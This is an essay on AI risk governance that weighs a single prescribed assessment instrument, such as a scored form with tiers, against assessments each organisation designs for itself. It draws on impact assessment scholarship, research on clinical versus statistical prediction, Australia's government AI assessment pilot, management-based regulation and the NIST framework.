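# One prescribed assessment tool or locally designed assessments in AI risk governance

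## What it means to prescribe an assessment

AI risk governance covers the laws, standards and working practices through which governments and organisations try to limit harm from AI systems. Much of it consists of requiring organisations to identify and record what could go wrong before they deploy a system. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski compared laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from the United States and the European Union and found that this kind of assessment was central to them. These laws and frameworks differ considerably over who decides what goes into the assessment.

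Suppose a public agency that pays disability benefits is about to use a model to sort claims. Some claims will go straight to payment, some to a caseworker, and some to the fraud team. If the model sorts badly, people who need money will wait for it, and some groups may wait more often than others. The ministry that regulates all the agencies wants this one to assess the risk first. The ministry could order a thorough assessment and leave the method to the staff who know the claims. Or it could send a form with a few dozen questions, a points table and a cut-off score, the same form it sends to the tax office and the border service.

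That form is an assessment instrument, a fixed set of questions, criteria or scoring rules for judging a system or an organisation. A uniform mandate is a rule that everyone it covers must use the same instrument. Local tailoring lets each organisation choose or design its own questions, methods and thresholds.

### Three kinds of instrument

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured account, usually made before deployment, of the harm an automated system could do and how the organisation will limit it. The idea comes from American environmental law. Since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies have had to describe a project's environmental effects before going ahead with it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from the AI Now Institute, adapted this for public agencies that use automated decision systems.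 An agency would assess its own system, tell the public about it, take comments, let outside researchers review it, and give people a way to challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. Many other versions followed. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that had found 38 distinct methods by 2021, which varied widely in topic and format.

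A maturity model is a set of ordered levels against which an assessor rates an organisation's practices. The rating applies to the organisation rather than to any single system, so the benefits agency would be rated on how it routinely tests models, whatever the state of this particular one. The best-known early example began when the US Air Force asked for help identifying contractors it could trust to write software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University responded with Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*. Its five levels run from "Initial", where procedures are ill-defined and costs may get out of control, to "Optimizing", where the organisation studies the causes of its errors and keeps improving.

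A security questionnaire is a standard list of questions that a customer, insurer or regulator sends an organisation about its security. Banks used to write their own, and suppliers had to answer each one separately. Shared Assessments, the industry programme set up in 2005 to fix this, says that inconsistencies between questionnaires delayed everyone. According to Bob Jones, a consultant who has written about its history, the programme's standard questionnaire began as a "parking lot" for questions that didn't fit an on-site inspection procedure that six large banks and the Big Four accounting firms were drafting. By 2007 it had become a separate instrument. Technology suppliers have equivalents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Level 1* (2026) is a set of yes/no questions for cloud providers, and in June 2026 the Alliance released a new version of its extension for AI systems, the *AI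 Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1*.

### Degrees of prescription

A regulator can prescribe an assessment in more or less detail. The least prescriptive approach is to state only principles, such as the five that a group of researchers published for algorithms in 2016: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. An agency with only these principles must decide for itself what a fair error rate is, how to measure it, and which results should cause concern.

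The next step up is a list of required contents. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation whose data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk must describe the processing, justify it and explain how it will reduce the risks. The EU's AI Act has a similar list for public bodies and some private firms that deploy high-risk systems. Bogucka and colleagues summarise it as saying that the assessment should cover the groups the system affects, the harm they risk, human oversight and the plan for managing risk. The benefits agency would have to write something under every heading, but it would still decide how much to write, which tests to run and what result counts as bad.

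A template goes further and fixes the layout, and often the wording, but leaves the answers open. Bogucka and colleagues built one at Nokia Bell Labs. They drew its requirements from the AI Act, a voluntary US risk framework and an international standard, then developed it over five versions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. They filled it in for an AI meeting assistant and showed the result to 13 people alongside a report with a more usual structure. The readers found the new report more complete. The trial was small, and the eight practitioners among the readers worked for the company whose assistant they were judging. The study is decent evidence that people can use a common form, but it provides little evidence that such a form catches harm.

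In a scored tool, each answer earns points, the total puts the system in a tier, and the tier determines what the organisation must do next. Canada's federal government has one that assigns automated systems to impact levels I to IV.

At the strict end, prescription also includes verification by someone other than the organisation. In the 1987 software method, every question takes a yes or a no, and a single trained team checks the answers. The team visits every contractor competing for the contract, normally for at least three working days each, and asks for documents and demonstrations to back up the yes answers that matter most. To reach Level 2, a contractor needs a yes on at least 80% of all the Level 2 questions and on at least 90% of a starred subset, so a contractor with 85% on both stays at Level 1. For Level 3, the assessors pool the Level 2 and Level 3 questions and apply the same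 two percentages, and so on for higher levels. The US Defense Department's current cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors is also at the strict end.

Humphrey and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the cut-offs were "arbitrarily established to promote consistency and objectivity". This is reasonable when everybody needs to use the same number and the right one is unknown, but it means that the contractor at 79% and the one at 80% may not differ in any way that matters.

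The ladder from principles to verified scores is a simplification, because a regulator can prescribe the questions, the scoring, the thresholds or the checking without prescribing the others.

| Scheme | Questions | Scoring | Thresholds | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR data protection impact assessment | List of required contents | Free | The organisation judges whether risk is high | Consultation with the data protection authority if risk is high |
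| Washington State bill on government algorithms | Required report with a mitigation plan | Free | Some uses banned outright | Sign-off by the state's chief information officer |
| Banks' standard security questionnaire | Fixed, though a bank may send only some parts | Free | Free | Each bank decides |
| 1987 software maturity method | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Visit by a trained team |

The Washington bill, which Kaminski likens to a licensing scheme, would have combined a fairly open-ended report with a strict gatekeeper. Under the banks' questionnaire, every supplier gets the same questions, but each bank then decides whether to take the supplier's word or send inspectors. Jones describes the questionnaire as the "trust" half of a "trust-but-verify" model. Neither "uniform" nor "tailored" fully describes either scheme.

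A regulator also chooses when assessment takes place. Kaminski distinguishes an assessment document finished before the system goes live from assessment as a continuing cycle of risk management. A regulator that prescribes a tool can still allow alternatives through an equivalence clause, which accepts an organisation's own process if that process covers the prescribed tool's content and is at least as strict.

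### What an assessment is for

How much to prescribe depends on what the regulator wants from the assessment, and it may have several aims at once. It may want the team building the claims model to stop and think while the model is still easy to change. It may want to sort systems into tiers, so that the heavy duties fall on the claims model and not on the tool that books meeting rooms. It may want someone to answer for the result when a claimant loses a payment. It may also want to learn about the whole sector through aggregation, which means combining many assessments.

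Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), explains why one design can serve some of these purposes and fail others. He names two goals for impact assessments: to make developers consider social harm early, and to produce a record that others can use for accountability and future policy. Closed questions (yes/no or tick-box) help somewhat with the first goal, because a designer who has to say whether the system uses personal data will at least think about it.

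They add much less to the record. Suppose the claims team reports that its model uses personal data and that the data comes from one source. The ministry still doesn't know why the team chose that source, whether a better one existed, or whether the choice made the model harsher on some claimants. An open question (describe your data, where it came from, why you chose it and what effects you expect) would bring out most of that. Selbst makes the same point about a hiring algorithm, and adds that a form can include a question about the system's sector, followed by the same general questions for every sector. If a problem comes to light three years later, investigators looking for the decision that caused it will get much more help from a written explanation than from a column of ticks.

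Selbst's conclusion that closed questions fail the record-keeping goal entirely seems too strong. A ministry that wants to know how many of its 200 systems make decisions with no human review can count ticked boxes in an afternoon, whereas with open answers someone would have to read 200 essays. Open answers are better for discovering problems nobody had thought of, and closed answers are better for measuring how widespread a known problem is. Sorting systems into tiers also requires closed answers, or at least a person who grades the open ones consistently.

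Accountability depends less on the questions in an assessment than on who sees the answers. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws this lesson from environmental assessment, where the structure of the accountability relationships has mattered more than what the reports were required to contain. Under the American environmental model, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and has to respond to them in the final version. Organisations that carry out a data protection assessment under the GDPR do not have to publish even a summary. A claimant whose payment had stopped could therefore use a report published under the first model, but might never learn that an equally thorough one existed under the second.

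The hope that an assessment will make a team think is the most fragile of the four. Selbst points out that assessors always have some discretion because they are the people who know the system, and that fear of liability and the pursuit of profit will push firms towards doing the minimum. The hope for a useful record is less fragile, since policymakers can learn from many assessments even if some are poor. Selbst was writing about private companies. A benefits agency doesn't seek profit, but pressure from a launch date or a minister can also push it towards doing the minimum.

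### Why scores invite gaming

All these instruments measure a proxy for harm. Nobody can directly measure the harm a claims model will do, so the form records something easier to observe, such as whether a human reviews the decisions. Metcalf et al. (2021) say the task for impact assessment is to keep "impact", the thing the assessor evaluates, as close as possible to the real harm. They also note that people with unequal power contest what counts as an adequate assessment.

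The gap matters more once decisions depend on the score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people start using it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities, gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* presents both versions. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related law that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

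Gaming an assessment means improving the score without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. If the ministry's form lowers the risk score when a person reviews each rejected claim, the agency could hire one clerk who approves several hundred of the model's rejections an hour. The score would drop a tier, but the same people would lose their benefits. This is an example of Goodhart's law, because the answer "yes, a human reviews it" used to be informative and now carries very little information. Under Campbell's law, the form can also make the service worse, for example if the agency moves experienced caseworkers off difficult claims to staff the review desk.

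Knowing the questions in advance need not have this effect. Humphrey and colleagues wanted contractors to have them, so that they would get better at writing software as they prepared. Teaching to the test is fine if the test is good enough. But in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) expressed some regret that too many people had taken the questionnaire for "the model" itself, when the institute had meant it as a simple way to find weak spots.

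### Four points in dispute

People who favour one prescribed tool and people who favour local design mostly want the same things from an assessment, but they disagree on four points that evidence can test.

- Comparability: do equal scores from one tool mean equal risk, whoever did the scoring? If they don't, a ministry that adds up the scores of 200 systems has a total that means very little.
- Gaming: do organisations that know the scoring rules work on the score or on the risk?
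- Unlisted risk: does a fixed form draw attention away from a risk that no question covers, often because the risk is new?
- Local design: do organisations with a free hand write sharper questions about their own systems, or do they write easy ones, or put the assessment off until someone asks for it?

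## The case for one prescribed tool

Suppose the ministry oversees 200 automated systems. It has a handful of staff who could examine one properly, and most of its agencies have never assessed an AI system before. The argument for sending every agency the same form has five premises:

1. A regulator can't examine everything, so it must compare systems to decide where to look.
2. It can only compare systems if everyone answers the same questions on the same scales.
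3. Organisations with little expertise need a floor, meaning a minimum that someone more expert has written for them.
4. An organisation that designs its own test can design one that it passes.
5. If riskier systems carry heavier duties, everyone needs the same rule for deciding which systems are riskier.

One of these premises can fail while others hold. If scores from one form were not comparable between agencies, the case would be much weaker, but an inexperienced agency would still need a minimum standard. Someone who cares only about comparison could accept a very short form.

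### Deciding where to look

Suppose ten of the 200 systems are doing serious harm and the ministry's staff can examine ten systems a year. If they choose at random, they will find one harmful system every two years on average. Now suppose a common form puts 40 systems in its top tier, including eight of the ten harmful ones. If the staff choose their ten systems from that tier, they will find an average of two harmful systems in the first year. Even this mediocre form, which misses two harmful systems and raises 32 false alarms, makes the staff four times as effective.

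Without a common form, the ministry has to work from whatever each agency chose to write. A frank agency that lists twelve worries about its model will look worse than one that lists two, and the ministry may well visit the wrong agency.

Australia's federal government uses common criteria for this kind of sorting. According to ACS (2025), the country's professional body for IT workers, the government's AI policy covers any use whose failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm. It also covers uses that influence administrative decisions, affect the public without human review, or involve sensitive or classified data. Staff tick the criteria that apply. The criteria help to identify uses that need extra oversight and give "a clearer picture of the types of uses across government", according to *Basic information*, a guidance page from the Digital Transformation Agency, which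 advises the government on digital projects.

Complaints will miss many systems, because a claimant whose payment is late usually doesn't know that a model sorted the claim. This weakens the objection that regulators can already decide where to look, without scoring anything, by following complaints, news stories and court cases. A better objection is that a few facts may well sort the 200 systems about as well as a long questionnaire: how many people a system affects, whether it affects their income or liberty, and whether anyone reviews its decisions. Collecting those facts would still require a common form, but it could be one page long.

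### Putting unlike systems on one scale

Sociologists call the next step commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social-Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as comparing different things by a common metric. The benefits model and a face-matching camera at the border have very little in common, since the first can wrongly stop a payment and the second can wrongly stop a traveller. To put both on one scale, someone has to decide how many late payments are as bad as one wrongful detention.

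Every points table contains decisions like this, even if nobody made them consciously. If "uses personal data" adds three points and "a person reviews each decision" subtracts three, then human review fully makes up for the use of personal data.

Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a mode of power, and they discuss what is at stake in calling two things incommensurable, or impossible to put on one scale. An opponent of the uniform mandate can make that claim about detention and late payments. In *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) warn that numbers built from other numbers, such as indices and ratings, often circulate far from where they were produced and may seem more precise than they are. A minister who reads that 140 systems are in Tier II may not know that one agency guessed half its answers.

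Supporters can accept most of this and reply that the ministry has to trade these harms off anyway. An official who reads 200 free-form assessments and picks ten systems to visit has also weighed detentions against late payments, but in private. If the ministry publishes a points table, a claimants' group can see the weights and object to them. This seems right, although it helps only if the group can get the table changed. Publishing the table also doesn't deal with false precision. To address that, the ministry would need to pass on the answers along with the total.

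### Fixed rules and expert judgement

An alternative to a points table is to have an experienced official read each assessment and form an overall view. Psychologists have studied a similar choice for decades, mostly in medicine, mental health and education. In a typical study, an expert and a formula use the same information about the same people to predict an outcome, such as a diagnosis or a grade, and researchers check which was more accurate. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies and found that formulas did better.

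*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a much larger review, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they performed about equally well. So a formula is often no better than an expert, but it is rarely much worse, and it always gives the same answer from the same information. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviews to draw on, which is a reason to doubt that a good conversation with the agency would be enough for an assessment.

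The most useful work for thinking about AI assessment forms is the psychologist Robyn Dawes's research on linear models, which add up several weighted factors to predict an outcome. A "proper" model uses the weights that predict best. An "improper" one uses equal weights or weights chosen another way, such as by intuition. Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even improper models predict better than expert intuition.

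Dawes, for example, compared the ratings that the University of Oregon psychology department's admissions committee gave students with the ratings faculty gave them later. The correlation was 0.19, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and weighting the three equally gave 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students. The data also leave out every applicant the department rejected, which probably makes the committee look worse than it was.

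Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting takes a lot of data. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20 cases for each factor. A form with 40 questions would therefore need 600 to 800 systems with known outcomes for fitted weights to be worth using. The ministry has 200 systems, and it knows the outcomes for almost none of them.

Dawes explains these results by arguing that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula combining the coded features did.

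A formula can even be more accurate than the expert whose judgements it is based on. Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who were distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, and 26 of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicting bankruptcies classified 74% of firms correctly, against 72% for the formulas. Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the data. The ministry could use Goldberg's method and base its points table on how its best official has judged past cases.

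All this research concerns outcomes that somebody later observed, such as patients' deaths, firms' bankruptcies and students' ratings. For AI systems, hardly anyone records whether the harm an assessment predicted actually happened. Dawes considered a similar problem in graduate admissions. Schools would like to admit people who will flourish professionally, but nobody can measure that, at least not for decades. He suggested combining measures that probably point towards it, such as test scores and grades. A points table for AI risk is the same sort of improper model, with questions chosen by experts and weights chosen by intuition. The argument for trusting it is an extrapolation from settings where someone could check the predictions.

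The extrapolation has two weak spots. First, the method works well when each factor points the same way regardless of the others, and questions about AI don't always meet that condition. Human review, for instance, does little to lower the risk when the reviewer is a clerk approving hundreds of rejections an hour. Second, an agency that fills in a risk form is reporting on itself, whereas the Oregon applicants did not assign their own test scores.

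So the research is a decent reason to have staff answer specific questions and to combine the answers by a fixed rule, but little reason to trust any particular rule. Governments could get better evidence by recording outcomes. For example, the ministry could count how often appeals overturn the claims model's rejections, do the same for other systems, and check whether systems with higher scores have more reversals.

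### A floor for organisations with little expertise

Australia's stated reasons for adopting a common tool are mostly about gaps and inconsistencies in how agencies assess risk. Until recently, each agency decided for itself how to govern individual uses of AI. In *Findings and recommendations*, its report on a pilot of the draft tool, the Digital Transformation Agency found that practice was inconsistent and not always comprehensive, and warned that agencies could miss risks as a result. It also reported that staff who filled in assessments "don't know what they don't know", and were sometimes unaware of how AI could create or worsen risks.

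The government also hoped that a common tool would encourage agencies to use AI. Agencies in the pilot were reluctant to invest in complex projects without clear criteria for showing the public that their use was safe. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) launched the final tool in December 2025 and described it as covering AI-specific risks that existing processes might not fully address. Under the revised policy, agencies must complete an assessment of each use within its scope before deploying it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set the first new requirement to start in June 2026 and the rest in December 2026.

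The best evidence for the floor comes from the late 2024 pilot. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 21 agencies volunteered and reported 43 assessments, and 16 of them returned 23 surveys. In 65% of the surveys, staff said the tool had helped them identify risks that their existing processes would have missed. Even large agencies with extensive processes of their own reported this. About four in ten respondents said the assessment had led to a change in the project, which is perhaps stronger evidence because it concerns something they did.

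These are opinions from a small group of volunteers, mostly about low-risk projects, and the body that surveyed them was responsible for the tool. It studied how agencies completed the assessments rather than what they wrote in them. Nobody checked whether the extra risks were real or whether the changes made anyone safer.

Critics can object that a common form doesn't supply the expertise an agency lacks. In the pilot, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging part, and staff with little background in risk, data or IT struggled to apply the questions to their own projects. Supporters can fairly reply that someone who can't interpret a question about bias is unlikely to think of it without being prompted. Guidance also helps. Nearly 90% of responses rated the guidance for the Australian tool as helpful or very helpful.

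A harder objection is that the required minimum may become the most that agencies do, because staff who have completed the official form will feel they have finished. Supporters can tell agencies that the form is a minimum, but they can't make a busy team do more than it has to. Agencies that already do more can end up doing the same work twice, as some in the pilot complained, and Australia's final policy has an equivalence clause for them.

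### Tests that their authors can pass

Suppose the benefits agency writes its own test for the claims model and requires the model to be right at least 90% of the time. The model gets 94% of 10,000 past claims right, so it passes. But 200 of its 600 mistakes affect the 500 claimants with rare medical conditions, an error rate of 40% for that group. The model would have failed a test that measured error rates for small groups.

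This can happen without bad faith. The team that built the model probably aimed for overall accuracy, so it would naturally test for that. Bad faith would be hard to detect anyway, because the agency has told no lies. If the ministry prescribes a question about small groups, the agency has to report the 40%, leave the question blank or write something false, and an inspector can catch the last two. New Zealand's review of its own agencies gives some evidence of how often organisations that design their own tests make them easy.

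Opponents can answer that the ministry should let agencies choose their own tests and have outsiders review the choices. This would work for a few important systems. For 200 systems, the reviewers would have to judge 200 different tests as well as the results, and they would need to know each agency's work nearly as well as the agency does.

A more awkward objection is that the body that writes a central tool has interests too. The Digital Transformation Agency wants Australian agencies to use AI safely, but it also wants them to use more of it, and argues that higher-risk uses could bring the greatest value. A government that writes the test for its own departments could write one that most of its systems pass. Outsiders can at least criticise a single public test, as they could when the Australian draft came out during the pilot, but only if the government publishes the tool and someone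 outside reads it.

### One rule for assigning tiers

In the Australian pilot, the risk rating decided how much work staff had to do. If staff rated every risk as low in the third of the assessment's eleven sections, a senior official could endorse the project and the assessment ended there. If they rated any risk as medium or high, they had to complete the other eight sections, including a legal review that could take weeks. The government also planned a committee to advise on high-risk uses across the public service.

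If agencies set their own thresholds, two of them could buy the same model from the same supplier, and one would require a legal review while the other required only a signature. Claimants at the second agency would have less protection for no good reason. Agencies would also have a motive to set the threshold high, since a low rating saves weeks of work.

But agencies can apply a common rule differently. The pilot's risk questions were open-ended, and staff had to rate each risk after allowing for any measures they planned to take against it. The Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. The benefits agency, for instance, could count its planned human review, rate the risk as low and stop at the third section. It would then miss the later questions about testing, monitoring and human intervention, where it would have had to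 explain how the review would work.

Something like this may have happened in the pilot. At least 22 of the 43 assessments ended at the third section, and agencies reported only two high-risk uses. The Digital Transformation Agency suggested several possible explanations, including the pilot's short length, a shortage of complex projects, and staff unfamiliar with AI rating risky uses as low-risk. Nobody independently rated the same projects, so the number of underrated uses is unknown.

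It proposed that staff rate the risk before any mitigation and use more objective criteria. Supporters of a common tool can fairly say that this fixes a badly worded question and leaves their principle intact. But it also commits them to more than a shared template. For tiers to mean the same thing everywhere, the regulator has to set the scoring and cut-offs as well as the questions, and probably has to check some of the answers.

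## The case for locally designed assessments

Supporters of locally designed assessments argue that the people closest to a system may know about risks that a prescribed tool misses. Suppose disability claimants whose condition comes and goes tend to fill in their claims on good days, because on bad days they can't. A model trained on those claims will rate these people as healthier than they are. An experienced caseworker at the benefits agency may well know when these claimants file. The ministry that wrote the prescribed form probably doesn't, so the form has no question about it.

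Supporters also argue that risk depends on use. The agency could use the claims model to decide which file a caseworker opens first, or it could let the model stop payments automatically. The second use is far more dangerous, though the model is the same. A single form for the whole government has to cover both uses, along with border cameras and tax audits, so its questions will be general.

The other arguments are about how people and institutions behave. Staff who must work out for themselves what could go wrong will think harder than staff who answer someone else's questions. A ministry may take years to revise a form, while an agency can replace its AI model in a month. People who receive a form also tend to treat filling it in as their whole task.

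### Requiring a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives a general theory of when to leave such decisions to the regulated organisation. It describes three ways to regulate. A regulator can tell an organisation which equipment or methods to use (technology-based regulation), tell it which result to achieve (performance-based regulation), or require it to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them (management-based regulation).

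American meat and poultry plants have worked this way since the late 1990s. Each plant maps its process and finds the points where it can control contamination. The plant, not the government, sets a limit for each point and records whether it stays within that limit.

A technology rule works when organisations resemble each other and their technology is stable, because one method then suits nearly all of them. A performance rule works when the regulator can measure results cheaply. Management-based regulation is most useful when neither is true. Meat safety is an example, because plants vary widely, inspectors can't see or smell bacteria, and some meat has to ship before the laboratory results arrive.

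Locally designed assessments suit government AI systems because these systems vary enormously and their harms are often hard to observe. Some harms can be measured, though. Where the ministry can count how many rejected claims are overturned, it could set a maximum rate and let the agency decide how to stay under it, which might protect claimants better than any kind of assessment.

The theory also leaves open how much freedom the organisation should have. Among management-based rules, a Massachusetts law requires little more of firms than a comprehensive evaluation of ways to use less of certain toxic chemicals, while the federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a firm's operating procedures must cover. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can't enforce vague criteria fairly, and that very specific criteria remove the flexibility that made the approach attractive.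 Someone could accept the theory and still want the ministry to write many of the questions.

### Reasons not to look

Coglianese and Lazer also give a simple model of when firms will plan. Planning costs the firm C. Carrying out the plan gives it a payoff M, which can be negative and is known only after planning. The regulator imposes an expected penalty P1 for not planning, and P2 for planning and then doing nothing. A firm that cares only about its own costs will carry out the plan if M > −P2. It will plan if E(M) − C > −P1, where E(M) is the payoff it expects before planning.

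In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. E(M) is therefore $100,000, and the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a problem that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing, E(M) falls to −$100,000, and the firm would not plan voluntarily even if planning were free. To get the firm to plan, the regulator would need an expected penalty for not planning of more than $100,000 plus the cost of planning.

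The benefits agency is in a similar position if a close look at claimants with rare conditions could delay the launch by a year. Local design also gives it an easier option than refusing to plan, because it can avoid the first penalty by writing an assessment that leaves out the question about those claimants. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm may most easily hide the hazards that only it has the expertise to spot. So the regulator has to see the underlying data, judge whether the plan follows from them and check that the firm carries it out.

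Food regulators struggled to judge safety plans that plants had designed themselves. In 2000–01 the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of those, the hazard analysis was incomplete, though local knowledge should have helped most at that step. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design. Officials in its two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need five more years to review all the plans they were responsible for.

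Yet the meat apparently got safer. Salmonella rates fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. This is encouraging, but the comparison has no control group. The department had also introduced limits on Salmonella and *E. coli*, with its own testing, as part of the same reform, so the improvement may have come from the planning or from the testing.

Massachusetts is a better test of planning alone, because its law didn't make firms carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state gave the law part of the credit for an 87% fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999, but emissions also fell by more than the national average in many other New England states without such a law. Planning alone probably works best when the plan saves money, as using fewer chemicals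 often does. Some improvements to the claims model would also save money, because wrong rejections lead to appeals, but others would help only claimants who never appeal.

Supporters of local design can reply that the ministry doesn't need to review every assessment. It could pick 5% at random each year and severely punish agencies whose assessments are superficial. But if an agency can save $100,000 by leaving out an awkward question, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to deter it, even if reviewers catch every omission in the assessments they read. Fining a public agency that much would mostly transfer money from one part of government to another. Suspending the AI system until the agency produces a proper assessment seems a more credible threat.

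### Who decides what counts as harm

The claim that the organisation knows best combines several kinds of knowledge. The agency may have bought the model and have little idea how it works, while the supplier knows the model but has never met a claimant. Claimants know very well what happens to a household when a payment stops, but the agency and the supplier may not. In Selbst's view, private firms are good at the technical side but have no expertise in identifying which communities their products will hurt, or in asking those communities about it.

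Metcalf and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, go further and argue that the assessment process itself constructs the "impacts" it measures. People are harmed whether or not anyone assesses the harm. A harm becomes an impact when somebody has to answer for it and the parties have agreed on how to measure it. An environmental assessment, for instance, estimates how much a project will pollute a river compared with leaving the river alone, but it doesn't measure the illness that follows or the enjoyment people lose when they can't swim there.

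If this is right, a list of impacts is the result of a negotiation, and it matters who took part. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator can't settle the list by decree, because it lacks the technical knowledge and the links to affected communities. That supports local design. But they don't trust the organisation to settle the list either, because it will tend to define compliance as whatever it already does, its tools will measure only some kinds of harm, and no outsider can make it change the system.

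The main example is Facebook's 2018 assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar, which it produced with a consulting firm. The assessors followed international human rights guidelines and identified effects on security, privacy and freedom of expression. In their report, they mentioned genocide twice but never mentioned the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Supporters of local design could blame the standard list of rights, while supporters of a uniform mandate could blame the decision to let the company assess itself. The second explanation seems stronger, because a list of human rights doesn't prevent assessors from describing refugees.

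Metcalf and colleagues also describe an "assessor's regress". Knowing whether an assessment has caught all the harms requires knowing what the harms are, which in turn requires an assessment. They think the regress ends only when regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected communities reach a consensus in a forum that has the power to demand changes. This seems a little too pessimistic, because appeals, court cases and journalism reveal harms that no assessment predicted, and the ministry can use them to check an assessment after the fact. Still, the argument changes what "local" should mean, since an assessment that the claims team writes alone is local to the agency but gives claimants no say.

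### Can free text be hollow too?

The accounting scholar Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) gives the best-known account of how checking becomes a ritual. Political demands for accountability have spread audits from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment, and people now expect more of them than they can deliver. Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling and recording it. An organisation can then keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, or reshape the work to make it easier to audit. The benefits agency might do the first by hiring an assessment officer whom the claims team never meets.

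Distrust can also spread from caseworkers to their inspectors, which Power calls a "regress of mistrust." If the public doesn't trust caseworkers, it has to trust the inspectors, and soon someone proposes inspecting them too.

Power's argument does support the worry about form-filling. But it applies to any assessment that an organisation writes mainly to satisfy an outsider, and twenty pages of fluent prose can be as much of a ritual as twenty ticked boxes. With language models, such prose now takes almost no effort to produce. Power is also less gloomy than the book's reputation suggests. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) develops a model in which auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and can add value. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) offers that model as an answer to the book's critics.

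Selbst uses the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on employment discrimination to explain how compliance becomes an empty formality when firms choose its form. Discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do, so they created human resources offices, diversity officers and training courses. Judges then began to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, even where discrimination continued. This did not require bad faith, because managers translated the law into terms they already used, such as litigation risk. Selbst expects much the same from a mandate for each firm to assess its AI in its own way, because such a mandate is deliberately vague. In the published version of the article, Selbst predicts that assessments will improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation to do them well.

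This weakens the claim that writing an assessment makes people think, since the organisations where it does are the ones that needed the mandate least. People can also think while filling in a prescribed form, as the project changes in the Australian pilot suggest, although the pilot had no comparison group of staff who wrote their own questions. Experiments on checklists test a related worry, that a fixed list narrows what people look for.

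Selbst sees some hope in staff who care about the issue and have managers willing to back them. Over time, firms also tend to copy others in their field and hire people with the same professional training, so a few conscientious firms could improve practice at the rest. But firms can also copy poor practices. Privacy professionals have shared compliance routines at conferences, and some scholars think this spreads superficial ones.

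As a remedy, Selbst proposes that legislation state which harms count and set concrete minimum outcomes, while leaving firms free above that floor. This gives up part of the case for local design. But firms facing concrete demands are more likely to see the regulator as an opponent and do only what it can check.

### A framework without a pass mark

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the most influential flexible model, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (establish the context and who could suffer harm), Measure (choose and apply tests) and Manage (decide which risks to act on). Each heading has a list of outcomes to aim for, and organisations choose the ones that fit. NIST doesn't tell them how much risk to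 accept.

The benefits agency could therefore use Map to record the problem with claims that people write on good days, and Measure to design a test for it. It could also conclude that the error rate it measured was acceptable without violating the framework. Two agencies that follow the framework may do completely different things, so a ministry can't use it to sort systems into tiers.

The history of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives some support to the claim that central rules lag behind technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before NIST published the framework, and NIST's companion profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks, came out in July 2024. An organisation using the general framework could start assessing its chatbots without waiting for the profile. But most organisations also need a push to update their own assessments, and a ministry could revise a prescribed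 form every year if it had the staff.

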